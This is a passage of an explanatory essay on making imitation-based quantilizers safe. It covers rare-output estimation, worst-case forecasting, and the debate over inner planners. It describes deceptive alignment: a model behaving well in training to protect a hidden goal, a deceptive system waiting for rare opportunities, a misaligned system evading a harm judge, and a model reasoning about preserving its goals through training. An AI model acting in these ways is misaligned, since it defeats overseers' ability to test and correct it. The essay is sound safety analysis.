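*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods for improving on plain sampling. Wu and Hilton used small language models with one, two and four layers that always output their top-scoring next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal digits or fragments of Python code. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind and chose up to 256 output tokens that appeared between once in a billion and once in 100,000 runs. They then used each method to estimate these frequencies from about 65,000 runs.

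Importance sampling makes the rare output common and then corrects for having done so.

1. Change the input distribution to favor inputs that produce the target token. One version measures how much each input token raises the target's score and makes the helpful tokens more common. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations that work together.
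2. Run the model on inputs from the new distribution.
3. Give each hit a weight equal to the input's original probability divided by its new one. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs.

Suppose an output occurs once in a million runs, and the new distribution makes every input that triggers it 100,000 times as likely. Then 1,000 runs produce about 100 hits, each with a weight of 1/100,000, and the estimate is one in a million.

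The method fails if the search finds no input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into a code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find a triggering input. The better of the two versions that Wu and Hilton tested has three steps.

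1. Record the model's internal activity just before the output for about 65,000 ordinary inputs.
2. Split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs. One part lies along a direction that favors the target token, and the other contains everything else.
3. Pair every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target.

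The estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent, and they may not be independent even if they are uncorrelated. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The next table converts Wu and Hilton's log-scale squared errors into typical error factors. A factor of 5 means an estimate was typically about five times too high or too low.

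| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Extrapolation, recombined parts | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

These figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies of other tokens. An engineer testing a real system wouldn't have those frequencies.

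In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling often estimated zero probability for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation with recombined parts gave estimates that were too high. They also tried splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method starts with many simulated records of internal activity, discards those furthest from producing the target, copies the others with small changes, and repeats. If half the records survive each of 20 rounds, the estimate is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

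Splitting had less bias than extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. Extrapolation did better when the scoring rule heavily penalized underestimates. That rule suits a safety test, because an estimate of zero might lead designers to select much too strongly. The benchmark is also imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a "true" frequency of one in a billion is calculated from only about four occurrences.

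### Rare harmful answers

A quantilizer's designers need a slightly different probability, the chance that an imitator sampling at random takes a harmful action in one fixed situation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate this probability for complete chatbot answers. They adjust a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version they sampled from. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can blend the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few words.

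The results matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but took 10 to 20 times fewer. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But the unsafe version has to misbehave in the same ways as the original. If the unsafe version rarely produces some type of harm, the estimate will usually leave that type out.

Angell and colleagues also show that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when they drew 10,000 answers to each. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Even 300,000 clean samples in one situation may therefore be weak evidence about a situation that differs only in wording.

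Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. Their method periodically shifts effort toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. In methods of this kind, copies of an unfinished answer share its weight, so the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate. Liu and colleagues report that their method is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling for both small and large models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general framework for such work and describes the field as in its infancy.

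Researchers may eventually be able to calculate these probabilities without running the model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with statistics describing the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer of a network changes those statistics. Using about as much computation as 5,700 ordinary samples, the method estimated, with a relative error below 30%, the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 runs. However, the networks had random weights and the inputs followed a bell curve. Extending the method to trained networks, which include any imitator of humans, is an open problem.

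### Forecasting the worst situation

Testing covers only some of the situations an agent will face. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the worst results from a small test to predict the worst result in a much larger deployment. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with a particular behavior.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of 100 to 1,000 queries.
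2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such high scores are among the queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability is two in a billion for the worst of 100 queries and eight in ten million for the worst of 1,000. Then −log p has fallen from about 20 to about 14, a factor of 0.7. Two more tenfold steps bring it to about 6.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about one in 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer could then show the behavior about 10% of the time.

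Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base models, using queries for instructions on making dangerous substances. They forecast the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries instead of the worst ten.

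Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to compute but excludes paraphrases. Forecasts of power-seeking and similar choices on multiple-choice questions were far more accurate, with an average error of about 15%. These choices are easier to forecast because the model often gives both options a substantial probability.

The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Designers would therefore have to collect test situations from the quantilizer's own operation, as with DAgger. Jones and colleagues did not forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test. They expect the method to work for billions of queries but lacked the means to check.

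### Telling the imitator from the humans

To estimate R, engineers have to compare the imitator with people. As in Ke and colleagues' method for estimating reverse KL, they can train a classifier on equal numbers of human and imitator actions from the same situation. For each action a, the classifier outputs s(a), the probability that the action came from the imitator. The ideal output is

s(a) = p̂(a) / (p̂(a) + p(a)),

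so s/(1 − s) equals p̂(a)/p(a). An output of 0.99, for example, means that the imitator is 99 times as likely as a human to take that action. As *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) explains, the ratio is exact only if the classifier is ideal.

This can work well with little data when typical cases matter most. *E-valuator* (2025) uses such ratios to check the work of AI agents, and a few hundred examples were enough to control false alarms.

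The probabilities of rare actions are much harder to measure. In the maximizer example, humans launch a maximizer once in a billion actions and the imitator does so once in 100,000. A training set with 100,000 actions from each would contain about one launch, from the imitator. The classifier should assign a probability of 0.9999 that a launch came from the imitator, but any other output would barely affect its average loss. Even an ideal classifier would identify the source of only 50.0005% of actions correctly, so an engineer could easily conclude that the imitator was a perfect copy.

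*Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) reports that one classifier-based method sometimes gave infinite estimates for extreme cases. More careful arithmetic made the estimates finite, but large errors in the tail remained.

The ratio p̂/p is also undefined for actions that humans never take. *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024) states that, in general, the denominator must be positive wherever the numerator is. Engineers can instead estimate p/p̂, which is zero for actions that only the model takes. But they would then have to distinguish a value of zero, which makes R infinite, from a value of one in a million, which makes R at least a million.

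### Tails that researchers can check

Researchers can calculate the ratio directly when the demonstrator is itself a model, as in the GPT-2-medium experiments by LeBrun and colleagues. In a longer run on 30 million samples, LeBrun and colleagues found that the new models underestimated the probability of genuine sequences, and that this error stopped shrinking well before the end of the run.

A model trained in this run estimated the probabilities of test sequences roughly correctly after a few random edits, but its estimates were much too high after as many as 30 edits. In another experiment, the model learned the probabilities of its training sequences almost perfectly but kept underestimating those of new sequences, so a test of probability estimates for rare sequences has to use sequences outside the training data.

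The errors were also larger when the language was more predictable. If the same is true of people, careful demonstrators who nearly always do the same thing may be the hardest to copy accurately. Studies of rare outputs in newer models don't show whether those models make similar errors, because they measure p̂ without a known p to compare it with.

Human actions are easier to check when they lie on a numerical scale. In *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions*, Tee, De Candido and colleagues (2023) trained models on recordings of highway traffic to predict the extremes of drivers' acceleration. One of their methods is quantile regression. When it learns the 99th percentile, the penalty for predicting too low is 99 times the penalty for predicting too high by the same amount, so the average penalty is smallest at the acceleration that drivers exceed 1% of the time.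 Tee and colleagues also simulated drivers over many steps and give examples in which the models learned realistic extreme behavior.

Engineers can check such a model against new recordings by counting how often drivers exceed its 99.9th percentile for acceleration, which should be about once in 1,000 steps. If drivers do so only once in 10,000 steps, the model produces such extreme acceleration ten times too often. As with pooled chess positions, this checks only the average over many situations. It also needs enough extreme cases to count, and a million steps should contain only about ten beyond the 99.999th percentile. Text has no comparable scale on which engineers could rank every possible harm.

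### Harms that nobody has described

Tests of the imitator alone require a person or program to recognize the harmful action. If a program can recognize it, engineers can use that program to block it, so estimating its probability seems unnecessary. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single unwanted token would be easy to filter out, but they are more worried about harm that develops through long texts or a series of actions in the world.

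The objection is convincing when the check is quick and reliable, but some checks are too slow to run on every decision. An expert who needs an hour per plan could review the 3,000 top-scoring samples in about a year and a half of full-time work, but could never review millions of decisions. Estimates could also improve training. Wu and Hilton suggest adjusting a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. With importance sampling, this amounts to the usual practice of finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, but activation extrapolation might reduce the probability of failures that nobody has managed to trigger.

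Designers can broaden the definition of harm by asking another language model to judge each output, as in Wu and Hilton's example of asking whether some code contains bugs. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 and the real harm occurs once in a million, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real case. Wu and Hilton therefore recommend a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model couldn't meet it by accident. This leaves out many lesser harms. A judge can also miss harm, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could evade theirs. This is especially concerning for a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it.

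If the judge completely misses a type of harm, the estimated probability is zero and the filter lets that harm through. Quantilizers are supposed to protect against these harms, but that protection depends on R being small, which samples of behavior can't show.

Engineers can get some indirect evidence, without deciding which actions are harmful, by training an imitator of another model whose probabilities they know, using the method they plan to use for humans. They would draw 300,000 samples from the imitator and calculate p̂(a)/p(a), the imitator's probability divided by the original model's, for each. If no ratio exceeds 10, they can be 95% confident that actions overstated more than tenfold make up less than one in 100,000 of the imitator's actions. A 0.01-quantilizer would then take such actions less than once in 1,000 decisions, even if they scored highest.

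If costs are capped at C, the quantilizer's expected cost in the rehearsal would be at most C/1,000 plus 1,000 times the demonstrator's expected cost. Designers could apply this result to people only by assuming that people are as easy to copy as the model, but people are probably harder to copy.

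## The dispute over whether a good predictor of humans contains its own planner

All the copying errors so far could result from too few records, or from a model too simple to represent the people it copies. Some AI safety researchers worry about a different kind of error. They think a model might copy people well because it contains an inner optimizer that makes plans, and that this optimizer might have goals no demonstrator had. Others think this is very unlikely in a system trained only to imitate.

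### Copying people who plan

David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, sets out the worry in three steps.

1. People plan. A flexible model that favors simple explanations should therefore learn to imitate their decisions by approximating the planning behind them.
2. The model probably won't learn exactly the human kind of planning.
3. It may therefore plan in a way that people wouldn't, and pursue power or resources as a means to its ends.

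Krueger gives the example of a model that imitates a person who plans only a limited time ahead, and learns the planning but not the limit. A learner biased toward simplicity might learn "maximize profit" rather than "make a decent profit this year, and don't do anything your colleagues would find alarming," because the first instruction is shorter.

Krueger also lists objections to his own argument. The model may lack the context behind a person's decision, so its solution could look very different from planning. Small mistakes in the copy might be harmless, and engineers could choose a type of model that can't plan. He says he is very uncertain how much the issue matters.

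### Predicting well in order to act differently later

The planner in Krueger's argument goes wrong by accident. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner that performs well in training because good performance protects its real goal, and calls this deceptive alignment.

In their example, a robot moves around a small grid. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and the trainers correct the robot only after each of the first two. If it heads for B on the first run, they change its goal to A, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A in both of those runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three.

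Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this. The inner optimizer must have a goal that extends beyond the next update to the model's parameters. It must have some idea of the behavior that training selects for. And it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

In 2016, Paul Christiano described how beings simulated inside a predictor could try to influence its predictions. Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor, treats every program as a hypothesis, including programs that simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that some of these universes would contain beings with goals of their own. These beings might make their universe output an accurate record of human behavior, then insert an error at a moment that suits them.

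### How quickly an inexact copy loses the original's good character

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, agrees that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he says it isn't obvious how fast this safety disappears as the imitation gets worse. He thinks the answer depends on how one measures the distance between the imitation and the person.

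A copy that behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would still be fairly safe, in his view, but one that merely passes for human in conversation would come with no guarantee against anything a human judge can't detect. For example, it might write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also secretly uses the computer's memory to send cellphone signals. R is one possible answer to Yudkowsky's question about distance. If people would almost never write such a program, a copy with a small R would almost never write one either.

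Yudkowsky also argues that imitating something exactly is harder than outperforming it. It is easier to build a program that beats the historical Go master Shuusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that imitated people exactly might therefore have to be more capable than any of them, and dangerous in its own right.

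Chess programs fit his claim, since engines beat the best players long before researchers could reproduce the mistakes of ordinary ones. Christiano, replying in the same post, concedes that perfect imitation isn't plausible. He hopes to rely instead on a smarter overseer with insight into the model's reasoning, and on finding the situations where the model is likely to behave worst.

### Why Cohen and Hutter think imitators are safe

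In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator might cause human extinction. They begin by arguing that an advanced imitator is likely to copy humans well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had such control, so an imitator that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor copy.

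This argument shows that the target of training is safe. It gives less assurance about rare actions, because a model can score very well as an imitator and still take an inhuman action one time in a billion. There are also no records of people with total power, so the claim about what they would do with it rests on general knowledge of people.

#### The reply to Krueger

Cohen and Hutter argue that demonstrators' recorded behavior is inconsistent with a planner that lacks human limits. Such a planner would try to take over the world if that were the best first step toward its goal, and no demonstrator has tried. Even very thorough human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from such planning.

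They also consider a model that acts like a human in most situations and optimally in a few special ones. They find this an oddly complicated explanation of the data, because a model of human behavior already covers every situation. The problem might arise again if every recorded action were optimal, but people can't recognize optimal actions well enough to assemble such a dataset.

The reply is convincing against a planner that could take over the world using a clerk's computer, because its behavior would differ from a clerk's in nearly every record and training would quickly rule it out. The reply is weaker against a planner that differs from the clerks only when an unusual opportunity arises. If no clerk in the records ever had a chance to move the company's money undetected, the records can't show whether the model has learned the clerks' honesty or just their habits.

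Neural networks also learn gradually, so a network might learn to plan before it learns the limits on human planning. Further training should correct this in common situations but might not in rare ones.

Cohen's earlier work on Solomonoff induction also showed that the cumbersome explanation keeps a small share of the weight, and a quantilizer can magnify that share. So an imitator can be safe to run by itself, as Cohen and Hutter conclude, and still be a poor base distribution for a quantilizer.

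#### The reply to the deceptive alignment argument

Cohen and Hutter first point out that the examples of deceptive alignment involve reinforcement learning agents, not imitators. They then make two further objections.

To plan for the time after training, an inner optimizer needs to understand that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs change its parameters and that its later outputs will affect the world. Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator's training gives the inner optimizer no reason to form these beliefs. It exists only because it helps with the current prediction, and it can make that prediction without assuming that anything continues afterward.

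Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that training would gradually remove the inner optimizer. To perform well, the network must contain a part that predicts what a human would do. During training, the inner optimizer's only useful job is to approve that prediction every time. This doesn't require an optimizer, so training would tend to replace the inner optimizer with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use.

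This is harder to argue if the same parameters do both jobs. Cohen and Hutter compare that case to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists of songs, then trains only on pictures. Its knowledge of songs would gradually fade. They say their argument is not conclusive because it depends on the design of future networks.

The claim about beliefs seems weak for language models. Their training text includes many explanations of how engineers train and deploy language models, and a model has to learn what these explanations say to predict them well. But knowing these facts doesn't give a model a goal that lasts beyond its next update. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a goal is most likely to develop when the training task requires it, for example because actions in one episode affect later ones. Predicting a person's next action doesn't obviously require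 the predictor to have a lasting goal of its own, even if the person has one.

The claim that training wears away unused parts of a network depends on how much pressure training puts on them. In a network with spare capacity, that pressure might be slight, and a part that activates only in situations absent from the records would receive almost no correction. So Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to doubt that deceptive imitators are likely, but they don't give an upper bound on the likelihood, which a designer needs to calculate R.

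#### The replies to the other four arguments

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction may require a subroutine that decides what to think about. Its goal would be accurate prediction, and controlling the world would help it achieve that, as it would almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that the subroutine's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation before the computation finished, so the simplest theory that fits its experience is that they affect only the computation. A detailed model of Earth wouldn't be enough to correct that theory, because the subroutine would also need a rule connecting its possible choices to a particular computer.

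In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate people pursuing goals must itself contain the ability to pursue goals. Cohen and Hutter agree that the ability may be there, but they distinguish computing a plan from carrying it out. An imitator might simulate someone who plans to build computers by sending emails and spending money, but the plan has no effect until the emails are sent.

That distinction protects people less when a quantilizer is attached to the imitator, because the quantilizer is designed to pick a high-scoring plan and act on it. The plan must still appear among the imitator's outputs, not just in an intermediate step.

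A 2022 story by Gwern Branwen raises the possibility that a text predictor comes to treat its own situation as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that the human authors it imitates don't know how to take over the world, so the story would contain no plan that works. (A role-played deceptive character can still do harm on a smaller scale.)

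Cohen and Hutter counter that Christiano's simulated beings would not make the predictor any simpler. The beings would have to pick out our world, and the place in it where the records come from, among all the possibilities. A direct description of our world has to pick out the same things, but it doesn't also have to describe the beings.

Christiano and Cohen debated this in the comments on Cohen's 2021 post, *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. Cohen objected that beings inside a program can't find out how it produces its output. In his example, the program has 80 output instructions with three options each, giving 3⁸⁰ combinations, and intelligence doesn't help anyone guess the right one. Christiano answered that the beings could write their message in many places at once, such as star-sized clumps of matter and the highest-energy events in their universe.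 He thinks a simple program is more likely to read from one of those places than from an arbitrary camera on Earth.

The two sides disagree about which programs are shortest, and nobody can run Solomonoff induction to find out. The disagreement matters less for a trained neural network, which is too small to simulate a universe.

### Planning inside trained predictors

Krueger's first step, that a model trained to imitate a planner will learn to plan, can be tested experimentally, and chess provides a good test. The policy network of the chess engine Leela assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. Networks of this type learn to predict the moves that a search program favors, so they imitate a planner, though not a human one.

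Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network without the search program. They chose 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't. In each puzzle, they replaced the network's internal activity for one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this for the square where Leela's next move would land after the opponent's reply, the average effect was equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The same change to the most influential unrelated square was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. A simple classifier could also predict that future move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

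Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the chess network Leela can process information about multiple lines of play and positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a chess network's learned habits can override its look-ahead, so finding a planner inside a network doesn't prove that the planner controls the output.

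Language models plan too, usually over short distances. Lindsey and colleagues showed in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, it represented the word "rabbit" before starting the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit."

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They tested Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is," where a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an." The 14-billion-parameter model did so in more than 80% of such cases, while the two smallest models always wrote "a." Switching off the representation of the planned word made "an"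 less likely. But in rhyming couplets, these models mostly chose a rhyme in advance without shaping the rest of the line to fit it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found planning more widely, in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They altered each model's activity at a single point, usually the last word of a couplet's first line, to push it toward a different rhyme. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. To check whether those words prepared for the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the ending. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance.

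Many of the 23 models were base models, which are close to pure imitators. Their results support Krueger's first step but not the later ones, because the goals in these experiments are a rhyme or a noun, which a human writer would also have in mind. Deceptive alignment would require a goal that extends beyond the text.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on prediction may encourage little planning because the model receives the correct earlier words even when it would have chosen badly. It never has to cope with the results of poor planning, whereas in reinforcement learning it does. Planning also increased with model size and after instruction tuning, so results from these small models probably understate how much current systems plan.

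### Models that reason about their own training

In October 2026, the safety organization Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasons without prompting about how its actions in training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it inferred its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could also preserve bad goals.

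OpenAI describes similar behavior in a model near the end of reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities. The model's reasoning about tests and rewards was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

These models are not pure imitators. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated workspaces. The reports therefore don't contradict Cohen and Hutter, who say their conclusion doesn't extend to reinforcement learning agents. The reports do show that a language model can form the beliefs about training that deceptive alignment requires.

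Designers could easily lose the protection of Cohen and Hutter's argument without noticing. For example, if an engineer fine-tunes a commercial chatbot on records of human behavior, the resulting imitator may keep habits of reasoning from the chatbot's earlier reinforcement learning.

### Why a planner is worse than noise

Suppose an imitator copies people perfectly except on one decision in a million. On that decision, an inner optimizer has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing a harmful plan that humans would choose one time in a billion. It also designs the plan to get the highest proxy score.

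R is then a million on that decision. The plan takes up the entire top fraction of a 0.001-quantilizer, so the quantilizer carries it out every time, although the imitator alone would do so only once in 1,000 times. The error adds nothing to the training loss unless the decision occurs in the training records, and even then it adds only about 0.001 nats on that decision, or a billionth of a nat averaged over all decisions.

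The table compares this planner with random noise that gives inhuman actions a one-in-a-billion probability on every decision, which adds the same average loss as the planner.

| Source of error | Inhuman actions per million decisions, imitator alone | With a 0.001-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that scores like ordinary actions | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Noise that always scores highest | 0.001 | 1 |
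| Planner that acts on one chosen decision | 0.001 | 1 |

A quantilizer would select noise just as often as the planner's action if the noise scored highest, but most noise is gibberish or a clumsy mistake, which scores badly and does limited damage. A planner can choose a high-scoring action and take it when it would do the most harm. The likelihood ratio is then largest among the actions that a quantilizer prefers.

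Testing is also less effective against a planner. If the planner affects only one situation in a million, engineers would be unlikely to test that situation, and they would find nothing wrong in 300,000 samples from an ordinary one. Forecasts based on the worst results of a small test assume that rare situations follow the same pattern as common ones, but a planner could break that pattern. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a deceptive system might look for opportunities that are very valuable to it but too rare to be likely in training.

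Yudkowsky estimates how much human data it would take to detect a predictor that reserves a millionth of its probability for corrupted messages. Each real human message is about one part in a million less likely under this predictor than under one that reserves none. A million messages therefore shift the odds between the two by a factor of about 2.7, and seven million shift them by a factor of 1,000. In his scenario, each message takes a person a day to produce. For the planner in the table, the same calculation gives about seven billion decisions.

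Christiano replied that a better method could probably work with a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor. Engineers would save much human effort if they could find the decisions on which a good and a bad predictor disagree, and ask a person only about those.

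## An imitator that asks the human when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a precise version of Christiano's idea of asking a person only about the decisions on which predictors disagree. Its imitator keeps many models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it lets the human decide. If the true human policy is among the plausible models, the imitator never takes an action with higher probability than the human would. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models' predictions instead, so even a model with little weight can make it take actions the human wouldn't.

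### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the human. Each has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1.

1. Whenever the human acts, multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models, but never more than 1/α of them.
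3. For each action, let p̂(a) be the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Take each action with probability p̂(a). With the leftover probability, θ = 1 − Σ p̂(a), ask the human to choose instead.

For example, suppose the imitator has two plausible models of a clerk who has just received an invoice.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator acting alone | Total with the clerk's answers, if A is correct |
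|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | 70% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Return it with a question | 30% | 39% | 30% | 33% |
| Send the money to another account | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the clerk | – | – | 10% | – |

Averaging the two models equally would give a 0.5% probability of diverting the money, even if the clerk would never do it. The cautious imitator never diverts the money on its own. If it asks the clerk and the clerk returns the invoice, the odds in favor of model B rise by a factor of 1.3.

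As the last column shows, the clerk's answers raise the total probability of returning the invoice to 33%, slightly above the clerk's usual 30%. In general, asking adds θp(a) to a probability that was at most p(a), so the total is at most (1 + θ)p(a). The likelihood ratio R for the imitator and human together is therefore at most 1 + θ. Engineers can calculate θ from the models alone, but they can't measure an ordinary imitator's R without knowing p.

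### How often it asks

Two theorems describe the tradeoff in choosing α. Let w be the prior weight of the true human policy and |A| the number of available actions. Theorem 2 of the paper is that the true policy stays among the kept models forever with a probability of at least

1 − α/w.

Theorem 1 limits how much the imitator asks:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where the sum runs over all time steps. Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must tend toward zero. The imitator may still ask forever. If θ falls as 1/√t, for example, the sum of its cubes is only about 2.6, but the imitator asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stops completely.

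Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the method in a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, the travel agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client quits when the evidence that the recommendations come from the wrong probabilities reaches 100 to 1.

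With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the travel agent an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps (plus or minus 53, over 20 runs), and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three in eight steps, so the imitator asked the agent for help with roughly 4% of requests. After 1,000 steps of one run, the plausible models' probabilities for one recommendation ranged from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

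If all the models start with equal weight, Theorem 1 limits the sum of cubes in this simulation to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, whereas 487 expected questions imply a sum of at most 487. With w raised to 10⁻³ and α to 10⁻⁵, the true policy stays among the kept models with a probability of at least 99%, but the limit is still uselessly high, at about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ per available action. With three actions, an imitator that makes one decision per second could ask the human every time for more than two trillion years without exceeding it.

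If α is set at a fixed fraction of w, the limit grows as 1/w⁴. The researchers call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest starting with a long run of human decisions, which would usually raise the true policy's weight before the imitator takes over. If half the models by weight confidently mispredict a decision, observing that decision roughly doubles the true policy's weight. But the weight would barely rise if the human behaved almost exactly as most of the models predict for a long time.

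The simulation's results are encouraging, but its task is easy because one of the 531,441 models is exactly right and the imitator can learn about each of the twelve choices separately.

### Bad events over a long run

Theorem 5 covers any bad event that might happen within t steps, such as a crash. Let b be the event's probability if the human chooses every action, and let s be the right-hand side of Theorem 1. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the true policy is still among the kept models, is at most

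t²s/(27W³), where W·e^W = (t²s/(27b))^(1/3).

(The printed theorem replaces W with a slightly looser expression in logarithms.) The limit tends to zero as b does, however harmful the event is. A related theorem bounds the reverse KL divergence from the imitator to the human, which ordinary training does not control. The total divergence over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step tends to zero.

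However, the limit on bad events shrinks very slowly as b falls. With three actions and the same w and α, the theorem guarantees nothing about a run of 1,000 steps unless the human's probability of the event is below one in 10^(180 million). Multiplying the factors of 1 + θ gives a much tighter bound. Each factor is at most 2, so the product over 1,000 steps is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. If θ is around 0.001 at every step, the product is only about 2.7.

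Even a small θ can cause trouble over a long drive. In the earlier tailgating example, a human who is too close to the car in front has a 1% chance of backing off at each step. Suppose one plausible model predicts this correctly, and another predicts that the human sounds the horn 1% of the time instead. Both models give staying close a probability of 99%, so the imitator stays close 99% of the time and asks the human the other 1%.

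But when asked, the human also stays close 99% of the time. The car therefore backs off at only one step in 10,000, as rarely as with the faulty imitator in the earlier example. A single decision by the human to back off would rule out the horn model, but the first one would take an average of 10,000 steps to occur.

A driver suddenly given control might look around and back off immediately, or might be too distracted to react. The theorem rules out both by assuming that the human acts the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions.

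### The cost bound for a quantilizer

A quantilizer can use the cautious imitator's probabilities as its base distribution. While the true policy is among the kept models, p̂(a) ≤ p(a) for every action, so

Q(a) ≤ p̂(a)/q ≤ p(a)/q.

The rest of Taylor's proof applies unchanged, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the *real humans*, with no factor of R.

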